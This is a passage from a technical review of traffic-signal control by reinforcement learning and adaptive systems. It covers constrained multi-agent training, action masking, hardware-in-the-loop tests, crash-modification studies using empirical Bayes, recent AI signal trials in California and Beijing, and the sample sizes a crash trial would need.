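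The controllers trained in CityFlow on traffic data from Hangzhou (16 intersections), Jinan (12) and New York (48). Every signal received the same reward, based on how many vehicles in the network were moving and how many were waiting. The three baselines were IPPO, in which each signal learns separately, MAPPO without the cost estimator, and QTRAN, which learns a value for the signals' joint actions and divides it among them. The baselines had the same constraints, but applied as a fixed penalty of 0.2 times the cost.

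MAPPO-LCE earned a higher reward than every baseline in all nine combinations of network and constraint. The table shows its average advantage and the baselines' learning rates, which may explain part of that advantage. MAPPO-LCE used a learning rate of 0.00005.

| Baseline | Reward | Vehicles served | Delay | Baseline's learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | +12.6% | +32.9% | −14.2% | 0.0005 |
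| QTRAN | +13.1% | +32.7% | −16.1% | 0.0005 |
| IPPO | +10.3% | +4.3% | −2.7% | 0.00005 |

The two baselines that served far fewer vehicles than MAPPO-LCE also trained with a learning rate ten times higher. IPPO, which had the same learning rate as MAPPO-LCE, came close to it on traffic flow. In Hangzhou under the GreenSkip constraint, MAPPO-LCE served 13.7 percent fewer vehicles than IPPO, with 17.9 percent more delay. When all three constraints applied together, MAPPO-LCE's average reward was only 0.2 percent above IPPO's, and IPPO moved traffic slightly better.

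Violation rates are the more important result for a constrained method, but Satheesh and Powell plot them without giving the numbers. They report that MAPPO-LCE had the fewest violations in almost every combination. With all three constraints together, it had by far the fewest in Jinan and New York. In Hangzhou it had only slightly fewer than IPPO, and IPPO was doing better by the end of training.

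It isn't clear that the changing multiplier, λ, produced these gains. Satheesh and Powell set the cost limit to zero, and the cost can't be negative, so λ can rise but shouldn't fall. It starts at 0.01 and has a step size of 0.0001. If 30 percent of lights break a constraint at the first update and 20 percent at the second, λ goes from 0.01 to 0.01003 and then to 0.01005. With one update per episode, as in the printed algorithm, it could reach at most about 0.15 after the roughly 1,400 training episodes. That is below the baselines' fixed weight of 0.2, although the two weights enter the training formulas differently. Running a baseline with the same learning rate at several fixed weights would show how much the changing multiplier adds.

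The experiment also provides no evidence on crashes. Satheesh and Powell mention reducing collisions as a challenge for adaptive signals, but they measured only reward, delay, throughput and violations. They describe the three constraints as ways to make signals more realistic and treat drivers fairly.

Fairness could still affect safety. Long red lights may frustrate drivers, and Chen and colleagues describe an earlier learned controller that penalized long reds for that reason. Shorter waits also seem to make pedestrians less likely to cross on red. But PhaseSkip and GreenSkip encourage the signal to change phase, and Satheesh and Powell suspect that they make it switch to poor phases too often. None of the three constraints limits how often the signal switches, so with the eight phases commonly used in these benchmarks, it could change phase every ten seconds and satisfy all three.

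GreenTime could interfere with a standard protection on fast roads, which uses detectors to end the green during a safe gap in traffic. FHWA says engineers may need to raise the maximum green slightly at these signals to allow time for a safe gap to occur. A strict cap would end some greens with cars still in the decision zone. To address rear-end crashes, a constraint would have to limit something like the number of drivers in that zone at the start of each yellow.

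### Removing forbidden phases

A limit on the average rate of safety violations still permits individual violations. Suppose a controller makes 360 decisions an hour and may choose an unsafe left-turn phase in at most one of every 1,000. It could make an unsafe choice about once every three hours and stay within its limit. A network of 48 such signals could make about 17 an hour.

Action masking prevents these choices by removing forbidden phases before the controller picks one. A policy network typically gives each phase *a* a score $z_a$ and converts the scores to probabilities. With a mask, only phases in the allowed set *A* take part:

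$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_{b \in A} e^{z_b}} \;\text{ if } a \in A, \qquad \pi(a) = 0 \;\text{ otherwise}$$

If three phases have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities of being chosen are 67, 24 and 9 percent. If a rule forbids the first phase, its probability drops to zero, however much delay it would save, and the other two rise to 73 and 27 percent.

A mask can depend on the current situation. To enforce a minimum green, it would remove every phase except the current one until the minimum time had passed. To prevent a yellow trap, it would remove any phase change that creates one. It could also extend the green while cars were in the decision zone, if the detectors reached back far enough.

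Velasquez Ortiz and colleagues, in contrast, only penalize premature phase changes, so their controller can still change phase early if the expected benefit is large enough. Other designers have used firm rules. Chen and colleagues describe one learned controller that takes no action while pedestrians are in the crosswalk and guarantees them a minimum green. Another passes the trained policy's output through logical rules taken from ordinary signal controllers. Filtering an action after the policy chooses it can block the same phases as masking. Du and colleagues' action correction worked this way and removed nearly all collisions in their test.

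When the mask that enforces the rules is applied during training, the controller learns the value of each phase given the options it will have in use. If an agency adds the mask after training, the controller's value estimates may include the option to switch at the next step even when the mask blocks it. The controller might then start a green that it would have avoided if its estimates had accounted for how long the green would last.

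Masks can also conflict. Satheesh and Powell suggest, as future work, turning their constraints into hard limits. Under a hard GreenSkip limit, a mask would remove every phase that didn't serve a light already skipped four times. But if a northbound left turn and eastbound through traffic reached the limit together, no legal phase could serve both, and the mask would remove every option. A designer would need a priority order, or a rule that serves one of them earlier. The same problem arises when a green reaches its maximum length while cars are still in the decision zone.

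A mask also depends on the quality of its rules and sensors. A rule against permitted left turns when oncoming traffic is fast does not protect a slow driver who misjudges a gap. If a rule relies on a detector, a missed pedestrian or vehicle can cause the mask to allow a dangerous phase. For the clearest hazards, an agency could avoid relying on sensors by giving every left turn its own arrow and leaving permitted turns out of the list of phases, though this would add some delay.

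### Local limits and network limits

In a network, a designer also has to decide whether the limit applies to each signal or to the network as a whole. MAPPO-LCE uses one average for the whole network, which can hide violations at a single intersection. If half the lights at one New York intersection broke a constraint and none did elsewhere, the network's cost would be only about 0.01. Every signal would receive the same small penalty, including the 47 that broke no constraint. Satheesh and Powell acknowledge that their method can't correct violations by individual signals.

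When each signal has a separate limit, all of them can meet their limits while the road as a whole has too many near misses. Suppose a city wants no more than 25 near misses an hour on a road with three signals, and gives each signal a limit of 10. If each has 9, all three meet their limits but the road has 27. Dividing the 25 equally would keep the total within the city's limit, but it might force a busy intersection to accept long delays while a quiet one used little of its allowance. The right division would also change as neighboring signals adapted to each other.

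Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warn that agents can together break a shared limit if each adjusts its own multiplier, the weight given to the constraint. In their method, each pair of agents has one Q-function for the main objective and another for the constraint, and the two are combined using a multiplier, λ. The agents then exchange messages to find a set of actions that works well across all the pairs. An operator can change λ after training without retraining the agents. In one of their examples, action A has a value of 10 for the objective and −5 for the constraint, while action B has 9 and −1. The choice switches from A to B once λ exceeds 0.25.

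That would be useful to a city that found too many near misses after installing a controller. But the experiments involve teams of up to ten simulated agents moving to target positions, and the theory doesn't fit traffic well. It assumes that each agent's next situation depends only on its own situation and action, whereas a signal's queue depends heavily on the signal upstream. The theory also requires some policy to stay strictly inside the limit, which is impossible with MAPPO-LCE's limit of zero. The warning about separate limits doesn't depend on these assumptions, but the proposed solution still needs to be tested on signals.

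### Running learned choices through real hardware

Most research simulators change the lights as soon as the learned program gives the command, or after a transition the researcher has programmed. A hardware-in-the-loop simulation sends the command to a real signal controller in a laboratory, and the simulated cars respond to the lights the controller actually shows. The State of Oregon's *HILS Instruction Manual* recommends such tests to catch costly errors before new timings reach the street.

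Zhang and colleagues built such a system for programs that choose phases in real time. SUMO simulated one four-way intersection, and a laptop exchanged standard traffic-control messages with a commercial controller made in 2021. A phase choice goes through these steps:

1. The control program picks a pair of phases, decides whether to move to the next pair in a fixed order, or sets the length of the next green.
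2. Software between the program and the controller converts the choice to a standard form and checks it for conflicts.
3. The software asks the controller for the new phases, and the controller runs its own yellow and red clearance.
4. The software reads the lights ten times a second until they match the request, and passes their state to SUMO.

In the phase-selection version, the program can choose only compatible pairs of phases, which has the same effect as permanently masking conflicting greens. The conflict check is a second safeguard, but the paper's conflict table appears to be reversed. It marks as conflicting exactly the eight pairs that the ring-and-barrier structure allows, including all four used in the experiment. The experiment ran, so this is probably a printing error. A similar mistake in installed software could block every legal request or let forbidden ones through, which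 is a good reason to keep a monitor that doesn't rely on the same table.

In the test, the software processed 216 commands in an average of less than a millisecond each. Phase changes took 5.18 to 5.20 seconds, compared with 5 seconds of programmed clearance. At 45 mph, a car travels only about 13 feet in the extra fifth of a second. The experiment shows that a controller can carry out such commands, but Zhang and colleagues didn't measure crashes, near misses or delay, so it doesn't show whether the commands are safe.

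They present their system as the first to support real-time phase control, but a Minnesota system was probably earlier. For MnDOT's *Toward implementation of max-pressure control on Minnesota roads* (2024), researchers ran max-pressure control, which involves no learning, through a different commercial controller. In *Assessment of Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Using Hardware in the Loop Simulation* (2015), Abdulhai, Abdulazim and colleagues had already argued for testing adaptive systems on real equipment.

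Hardware tests can reveal differences between training and operation that affect safety. Zhang and colleagues' software drops any new command during a phase change. This caused no difficulty because their program made a decision every 10 seconds. A controller that acts every second, like those at the nine signals trained for robustness to unusual traffic, would lose about five commands at every change. Researchers could run a trained policy on a system that drops commands in this way, count near misses in SUMO, and compare the count with that from the original simulation.

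Failures of the connection may be a greater danger. If the lights don't match the request within 10 seconds, the software stops sending commands until another program triggers a recovery. The controller normally changes phase in response to calls from detectors, but in this system only the software sends calls, so the signal would probably stay on its current green during a failure. On a real street, some of the waiting drivers and pedestrians might eventually cross on red. A monitor wouldn't intervene, because a long green isn't a conflict. An agency could guard against this by returning the intersection to ordinary detector-actuated control when the learned program stops responding. Zhang and colleagues plan to improve their error handling and to connect several controllers to test a network.

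## Crash records and street trials of adaptive signals

Crash records from working intersections reflect the behavior of real drivers, which has to be assumed in simulations and is absent from laboratory tests of signal hardware. US researchers have gathered these records for hundreds of adaptive signals, but those signals run conventional optimization software, not policies trained by reinforcement learning. Cities have begun to try AI-run signals, but the trials have so far produced figures on speed, stops and delay, not crashes.

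### Why a plain comparison misleads

Early evaluations simply compared crash counts before and after installation. FHWA's *Developing Crash Modification Factors for Adaptive Signal Control Technologies* (2021), a study of three states, cites two examples. One used a single year of data and found 35 percent fewer crashes at an intersection in Zagreb. In the other, the supplier of InSync, an adaptive system common in the US, reported that crashes fell by 15 to 30 percent but gave no estimate of uncertainty.

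A comparison like this exaggerates the benefit when an agency picks intersections that have just had unusually many crashes, because of regression to the mean. Suppose 100 intersections each average 5 crashes a year, and a city installs new signals wherever there were 9 or more last year. About seven intersections will qualify by chance, with an average of nearly 10 crashes. Next year they will average about 5 again, and the new signals will appear to have halved the number of crashes even if they had no effect.

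Agencies mostly install adaptive signals to relieve congestion, so the bias is probably smaller than for a treatment aimed at dangerous intersections. It may still be large compared with the effects researchers are trying to measure.

### The empirical Bayes method

*Safety Analysis and Crash Modification Factors of an Adaptive Signal Control Technology* (Osorio and Benekohal, 2019) uses the empirical Bayes method to estimate how many crashes six intersections in Champaign, Illinois, would have had without adaptive signals. It follows the *Highway Safety Manual*, a US handbook for crash prediction.

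The method starts with an equation that predicts crashes at a typical intersection from its traffic and layout. Osorio and Benekohal adjusted the handbook's equations to local conditions with data from 199 other Illinois intersections. The next step combines the prediction for the period before installation, $P_B$, with the number of crashes observed in that period, $O_B$:

$$E_B = w\,P_B + (1-w)\,O_B, \qquad w = \frac{1}{1 + k\,P_B}$$

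Here *k* measures how much similar intersections differ from one another beyond chance. If they differ a lot, *k* is large, and the intersection's own record counts for more. The last step adjusts for any change in traffic, using the prediction for the later period, $P_A$, and compares the result with the crashes that happened, $O_A$:

$$\text{CMF} \approx \frac{\sum O_A}{\sum E_B\,(P_A / P_B)}$$

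The sums run over all the treated intersections, and the full formula includes a small correction for bias.

For crashes between vehicles at four-way signals, the handbook sets *k* at 0.39. If the equation predicts 5 crashes in a year at an intersection and 10 occur, the weight *w* is 0.34 and the expected number is 0.34 × 5 + 0.66 × 10 = 8.3. If traffic stays the same and the intersection has 8.3 crashes the next year, the signal has made no difference, but comparing the two years' counts directly would show a 17 percent fall. With three years of data at the same rates, the false improvement would be 7 percent.

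In Khattak and colleagues' 2018 study of 41 Pennsylvania intersections, a simple before-and-after comparison shows a larger fall in crashes than the empirical Bayes estimate. The study's entry in CMF Clearinghouse's *Install adaptive traffic signal control* (2018), part of an FHWA database of crash effects, lists 405 crashes in 146 site-years before installation and 271 in 141 site-years after it. (A site-year is one intersection observed for one year.) The crash rate therefore fell by 31 percent, but the empirical Bayes estimate was a fall of 13 percent. Regression to the mean may explain some of the gap, and changes in traffic or differences in how many years each intersection was observed could also contribute.

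Empirical Bayes estimates can be unstable too. Khattak had applied the same method to 41 Pennsylvania intersections in 2016 and reported a 34 percent fall. The method needs a reliable prediction equation, and FHWA notes that treating this equation as exact makes the final estimate look more certain than it is. Full Bayes is more demanding but includes the equation's uncertainty in the result. Neither method can separate the effect of signal timing from that of simultaneous changes. Agencies often replace detectors and controllers when they install an adaptive system, and better detectors could prevent some crashes even under the old timing.

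### What the crash studies found

*Estimation of Crash Modification Factors for an Adaptive Traffic-Signal Control System* (Ma, Fontaine and colleagues, 2016) studied InSync signals in Virginia, using 235 site-years of data from before installation and 66 from after. Khattak and colleagues studied InSync and SURTRAC, a system developed at Carnegie Mellon University. *Crash modification factors for adaptive traffic signal control* (Tang and colleagues, 2020) used data from across Pennsylvania. *Safety Evaluation of an Adaptive Signal Control Technology* (Kodi, Kitali and colleagues, 2022) compared 42 Florida intersections that had InSync or SynchroGreen, another commercial system, with 47 that had neither. The Champaign signals also ran SynchroGreen.

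FHWA compared Florida intersections that had adaptive signals with 42 that received them only in 2017, after its crash data ended. Agencies had therefore judged both groups suitable for the technology. FHWA had no comparison group in Virginia or Texas and relied on a time trend instead.

The table gives crash modification factors (below 1 means fewer crashes). An asterisk marks results that were statistically significant at the 95 percent level.

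| Study | Adaptive intersections | All crashes | Fatal and injury | Rear-end | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, Virginia | 47 | 0.83* | 0.92 | Below 1 | Below 1 |
| Khattak and colleagues, Pennsylvania | 41 | 0.87* | 0.64* | Not listed | Not listed |
| Tang and colleagues, Pennsylvania | Statewide | Above 1 | Below 1 | Below 1 | Above 1 |
| FHWA, Virginia | 68 | 0.87 | 0.64* | 1.02 | 0.60* |
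| FHWA, Florida (full Bayes) | 45 | 1.04 | 1.03 | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| FHWA, Texas | 25 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.56* | 1.03 |
| Kodi and colleagues, Florida | 42 | 0.95* | 0.96* | 0.88* | 0.98 |
| Osorio and Benekohal, Illinois | 6 | About 1 | 0.67 | Slight fall | Slight fall |

Most of the estimates for all crashes are at or below 1, and none shows a significant increase. A South Carolina study, *Adaptive Signal System Safety Impacts*, also found fewer crashes on most of its 11 corridors, which have 109 signals in total. Adaptive signals therefore seem more likely to reduce crashes slightly than to increase them, but several of the results are weaker than they look.

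The two Virginia studies differ on which types of crash decreased. Ma and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to a drop in crashes that damaged only property. FHWA found no improvement in those (a factor of 1.02) but 36 percent fewer fatal and injury crashes. Both studies cover InSync signals on ten corridors, so they probably share many intersections. Fifty of FHWA's 68 intersections had only one year of data after installation. Without a comparison group, anything else that made Virginia's roads safer that year would count as an effect of the signals.

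The large fall in rear-end crashes that FHWA reported comes entirely from the 25 Texas intersections, all in the city of Tyler. FHWA assumed in its statistical model that rear-end crashes were rising by 16 percent a year both before and after the signals were installed in 2012, but it had only two full years of earlier data from which to judge that trend. The factor of 0.56 compares crashes after installation with the number projected from this trend. The model's estimates, with traffic held constant, put rear-end crashes 25 percent lower in the first year after installation than in the last year before it. They were back at the old level by the third year and 37 percent above it by the fifth. If the signals contributed to the later rise, 0.56 greatly overstates their benefit.

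The Florida result for angle crashes deserves more concern than FHWA gives it. The adaptive intersections had 245 angle crashes, compared with the 203 that the empirical Bayes method predicted, a significant increase of 21 percent. The full Bayes method estimated an increase of 24 percent, with a 95 percent interval from a 5 percent decrease to a 61 percent increase. FHWA reasonably prefers the full Bayes method and concludes that there is no evidence of a change. But most of that interval lies above zero, so an increase is more plausible than a decrease.

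Kodi and colleagues report a statistically significant fall of 4.2 percent in fatal and injury crashes. Even if the expected number of crashes were known perfectly, a change that small would need about 2,200 such crashes after installation to reach significance. Intersections in FHWA's Florida data averaged 6.7 such crashes per year. At that rate, 42 intersections would take nearly eight years to reach 2,200. Kodi and colleagues may have studied busier intersections, but their analysis may also understate the uncertainty.

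In Illinois, the estimated 33 percent fall in injury crashes reached only 87 percent confidence. Osorio and Benekohal take this as clear evidence of a decreasing trend, but 18 months of data from six intersections are too little to support so strong a claim. The estimate in a second CMF Clearinghouse entry that SURTRAC halved injury crashes is also based on a small sample, six intersections with a total of 12 site-years before installation. The study did not report the number of crashes afterwards, so the database's raters gave it the benefit of the doubt and entered 300.

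### Which kinds of crash fall

No type of crash improved in every study. Rear-end crashes came closest, with estimated factors below 1 in every analysis except FHWA's for Virginia (1.02). This fits the idea that drivers who stop less often are hit from behind less often. National Academies' *Crash Modification Factors for Automated Traffic Signal Performance Measures* (2026) supports this idea with crash data showing lower risk on approaches where more cars arrive on green. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the Texas estimate is fragile and only Kodi and colleagues found another significant reduction.

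Angle crashes show no consistent pattern. In FHWA's data, they fell by 40 percent in Virginia, rose in Florida and barely changed in Texas. Osorio and Benekohal report that a study by Fink and colleagues in Oakland County, Michigan, associated SCATS with 19 percent fewer angle crashes. Fink's study compared different intersections instead of following the same ones over time, so other differences between them could explain the result.

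Two studies of near misses that FHWA reviewed suggest why the results differ. In a simulation based on roads in Utah, SCATS reduced rear-end conflicts but increased crossing and lane-changing conflicts. The same split between rear-end and crossing risk may explain why simulations of learned signals disagree. At two intersections in Surrey, British Columbia, researchers filmed traffic before and after the city introduced adaptive control. Conflicts became 16 to 69 percent more frequent, depending on the road, and more severe. Travel times, which the system was meant to reduce, also rose. Adaptive control can evidently make traffic both slower and more dangerous when it is badly matched to a site.

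Fatal and injury crashes fell in most of the studies, sometimes by a third or more, but FHWA estimated slight increases in Florida and Texas. Tang and colleagues also checked whether the effects changed from year to year, as they might if drivers needed time to get used to an unfamiliar signal, and found no such pattern.

### How far the results carry over

The objective of these systems is much like an efficiency reward. FHWA describes their aims as reducing delay, balancing queues or keeping queues from blocking the next intersection. Their crash record is therefore relevant to the argument that a controller trained only to cut delay will neglect crashes. On US arterials, optimizing traffic flow without counting crashes has not produced a large overall increase in crashes. The highest numerical estimate for all crashes is FHWA's 1.04 in Florida, with a 95 percent interval whose upper limit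 is 1.17.

This may be partly because these systems have limited freedom. FHWA describes them as adjusting cycle length, the division of green time and the coordination between signals. They also keep conventional minimum greens and clearance intervals. The roadside cabinet would enforce those intervals on a learned controller too, but an acyclic one would choose its phases far more freely. The crash studies don't report how often the signals changed phase or how they handled permitted left turns, so they provide little guidance about a controller that behaves differently in those respects.

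SURTRAC is the closest of these systems to a network of learning agents. Each intersection plans its own timing and sends its neighbors a forecast of the traffic it will release. However, SURTRAC calculates these plans with a scheduling method instead of learning a policy from rewards, so training can't introduce dangerous behavior. Its crash results suggest that decentralized control can operate safely, at least at the Pennsylvania intersections.

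The comparisons also depend on what the adaptive signals replaced. If they replaced an outdated timing plan, any competent retiming may have provided much of the benefit. A learned controller that replaced an up-to-date adaptive system would have less room to reduce stops, but its behavior would be just as uncertain. FHWA's study covers wide urban arterials, and its results may not hold on a downtown grid with many pedestrians. None of the main estimates covers pedestrian crashes separately.

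### Street trials of AI-run signals

News reports often describe adaptive signals as "AI", a label that covers several technologies. The table shows what operators or developers have reported about four recent systems. None of them has published a study with a comparison group that measures crashes or near misses.

| Trial | Reinforcement learning? | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| San Anselmo, California: 1 intersection | None described | About 30% less time spent in traffic |
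| Haidian, Beijing: 13 intersections | None described | Speed up about 21%; congestion index down about 19% |
| Chaoyang, Beijing: 62 intersections | None described | Delay down at least 15% on average at main intersections; stops on main roads down 25.2% |
| Traffic-R1 | Yes | Queues over 5% shorter; operators' workload halved |

San Anselmo installed its controller in August 2025 at the busiest intersection in Marin County. According to USDOT's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026), the system tracks cars, buses, bicycles and pedestrians in three dimensions. Up to ten times a second, it simulates the outcome of each allowed timing plan and picks the most effective one. It therefore chooses by live simulation rather than by applying a trained policy. It can optimize for throughput or for safety.

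USDOT also reports that the system saved drivers a combined 91 hours, but does not give the time period. There was no comparison intersection. A local official told Governing that the statistics had not yet been worked out and that residents had said the intersection felt faster. The town has a $250,000 grant to extend the system to all 12 of its signals, which will then be able to communicate with each other.

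The supplier, Roundabout Technologies, presents safety as a selling point. Its slides, *Why Traffic Signals Need Richer Detection Inputs* (Pradhan), describe extending the red clearance for cyclists, protecting pedestrians in the crosswalk and keeping drivers out of the dilemma zone. They list red-light running among the results. Counting red-light runners before and after installation, with a comparison intersection, would be a useful test of these features. The slides also recommend shorter cycles to reduce waiting, but shorter cycles added conflicts in FHWA's simulations.

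Beijing's trials are larger. The Beijing Daily article *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) describes a system running at 19 intersections in Haidian district. A large AI model analyzes traffic volume, queues and congestion, and can generate about 200 timing plans within 50 seconds. When an intersection is congested, the system adds 1 to 15 seconds to the green light. The figures for speed and congestion come from 13 of these intersections, in the Sidaokou area. The article contrasts the system with fixed-time signals, a weak baseline, and mentions no comparison area.

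The Chaoyang system consists of five programs that its supplier calls agents. In 北京日报's *AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026), the supplier says they coordinate, diagnose, optimize, control and evaluate. These agents divide the work by task, not by intersection as in MARL. On one main road, drivers making a round trip past 58 signals outside rush hour now stop seven or eight times instead of 18 or 19. A reduction this large could well prevent rear-end crashes, but the article gives no crash figures.

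*北京AI大模型管理红绿灯，上半年重点路口零亡人事故* (2026), a July headline from the Beijing radio station 北京新闻广播, announces that an AI model manages the city's traffic lights and that key intersections had no fatal crashes in the first half of the year. This is not evidence that the signals are safe, because fatal crashes are so rare at any one intersection that a count of zero is normal. FHWA's Florida and Texas intersections averaged 0.05 fatal crashes a year each. At that rate, 13 intersections would have a 72 percent chance of no fatal crashes in six months, whatever controlled the lights. With 120 intersections, the chance would fall to about 5 percent, and a count of zero would be surprising. Even that result would be unconvincing if the "key" intersections were chosen after the fact.

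京报网's *北京红绿灯用上AI大模型！试点区域通行体验明显改善* (2026), an article mainly about Beijing's AI signals, also reports a 30 percent fall in accidents that is easy to misattribute to them. The fall was at an intersection in Xicheng, where the district removed a contraflow lane, widened the cycle lanes and improved the left-turn signals. The article gives no accident figures for the Haidian intersections.

Traffic-R1, presented in 2025, is the only one of the four clearly linked to reinforcement learning. It is a language model with 3 billion parameters that its developers trained in simulated traffic and then deployed on real signals used by more than 55,000 drivers a day. They reported shorter queues and less work for operators. These results show that a policy trained by reinforcement learning can run on real streets, but not how it affects crashes.

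### How many crashes a trial would need

A trial should be able to detect a change in crashes large enough to matter, and FHWA's economic analysis offers one way to set that threshold. FHWA values the time saved by an adaptive signal at $1.23 million per intersection per year and the average crash at $470,139. Its crash figure is more than eight times the $56,000 estimated earlier from Louisiana's mix of severities. At FHWA's values, 2.6 extra crashes per intersection per year would cancel the benefit of the time saved. The Florida intersections in its analysis averaged 15 crashes a year, so this would be a 17 percent increase.

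Suppose, then, that a city wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a 15 percent fall in crashes, using the usual 5 percent significance level. In a simple Poisson model, crashes occur independently at a constant average rate, and the logarithm of the ratio between two counts has a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_B} + \frac{1}{n_A}}$$

where $n_B$ and $n_A$ are the numbers of crashes before and after. For 80 percent power, the true effect has to be 2.8 times the standard error (1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for power). With equal periods and 15 percent fewer crashes afterwards, $n_A = 0.85\,n_B$, so

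$$n_B = \frac{2.8^2\,(1 + 1/0.85)}{(\ln 0.85)^2} \approx 646$$

To detect a 15 percent reduction in crashes, a city would need 646 crashes before the signal change and 549 after. At 5 crashes per intersection per year, that is about 120 to 130 site-years in each period, such as 42 intersections observed for three years before and three years after. Detecting a 15 percent increase would take about 750 crashes before and 860 after.

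The requirement is much larger for individual types of crash. This table repeats the calculation for a 15 percent fall, using the crash rates at FHWA's Virginia intersections.

| Type of crash | Crashes per intersection per year | Site-years needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6.52 | 100 |
| Rear-end | 3.54 | 180 |
| Fatal and injury | 2.24 | 290 |
| Angle | 1.88 | 340 |
| Fatal | 0.01 | 65,000 |

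This helps explain why the studies disagree about angle crashes. Even FHWA's study of 68 Virginia intersections would have needed five years of data after installation, and most of the intersections had only one year.

At 5 crashes a year per intersection, it would take more than a century to detect a 15 percent fall in total crashes at San Anselmo's single intersection, and about 11 years at all 12 of the town's signals. Chaoyang district could detect the same fall at its 62 intersections by the middle of 2028 if their crash rate is similar and police records from before June 2026 are complete.

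That figure is optimistic because it assumes that nothing else affects crashes. To rule out citywide trends, the district would need a comparison group. With 62 similar intersections under ordinary control, the same calculation requires about four years of data both before and after installation, instead of two. Real crash counts also vary more than the Poisson model assumes, which would lengthen the trial further. Assigning the new controller to intersections or whole corridors at random would be a stronger design because it would prevent the city from choosing sites after bad years, but the trial would still need enough crashes to detect a difference.

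Learning signals pose a problem that existing crash studies did not face. If the operator retrains the policy every few months, four years of crash records will cover many different controllers, and their average crash rate may be a poor guide to the safety of the current one. Freezing the policy for the whole trial would solve this but delay improvements, including safety fixes. Cities could check each new version sooner using near misses recorded by the signals' own cameras, and use crash records to judge the system as a whole.
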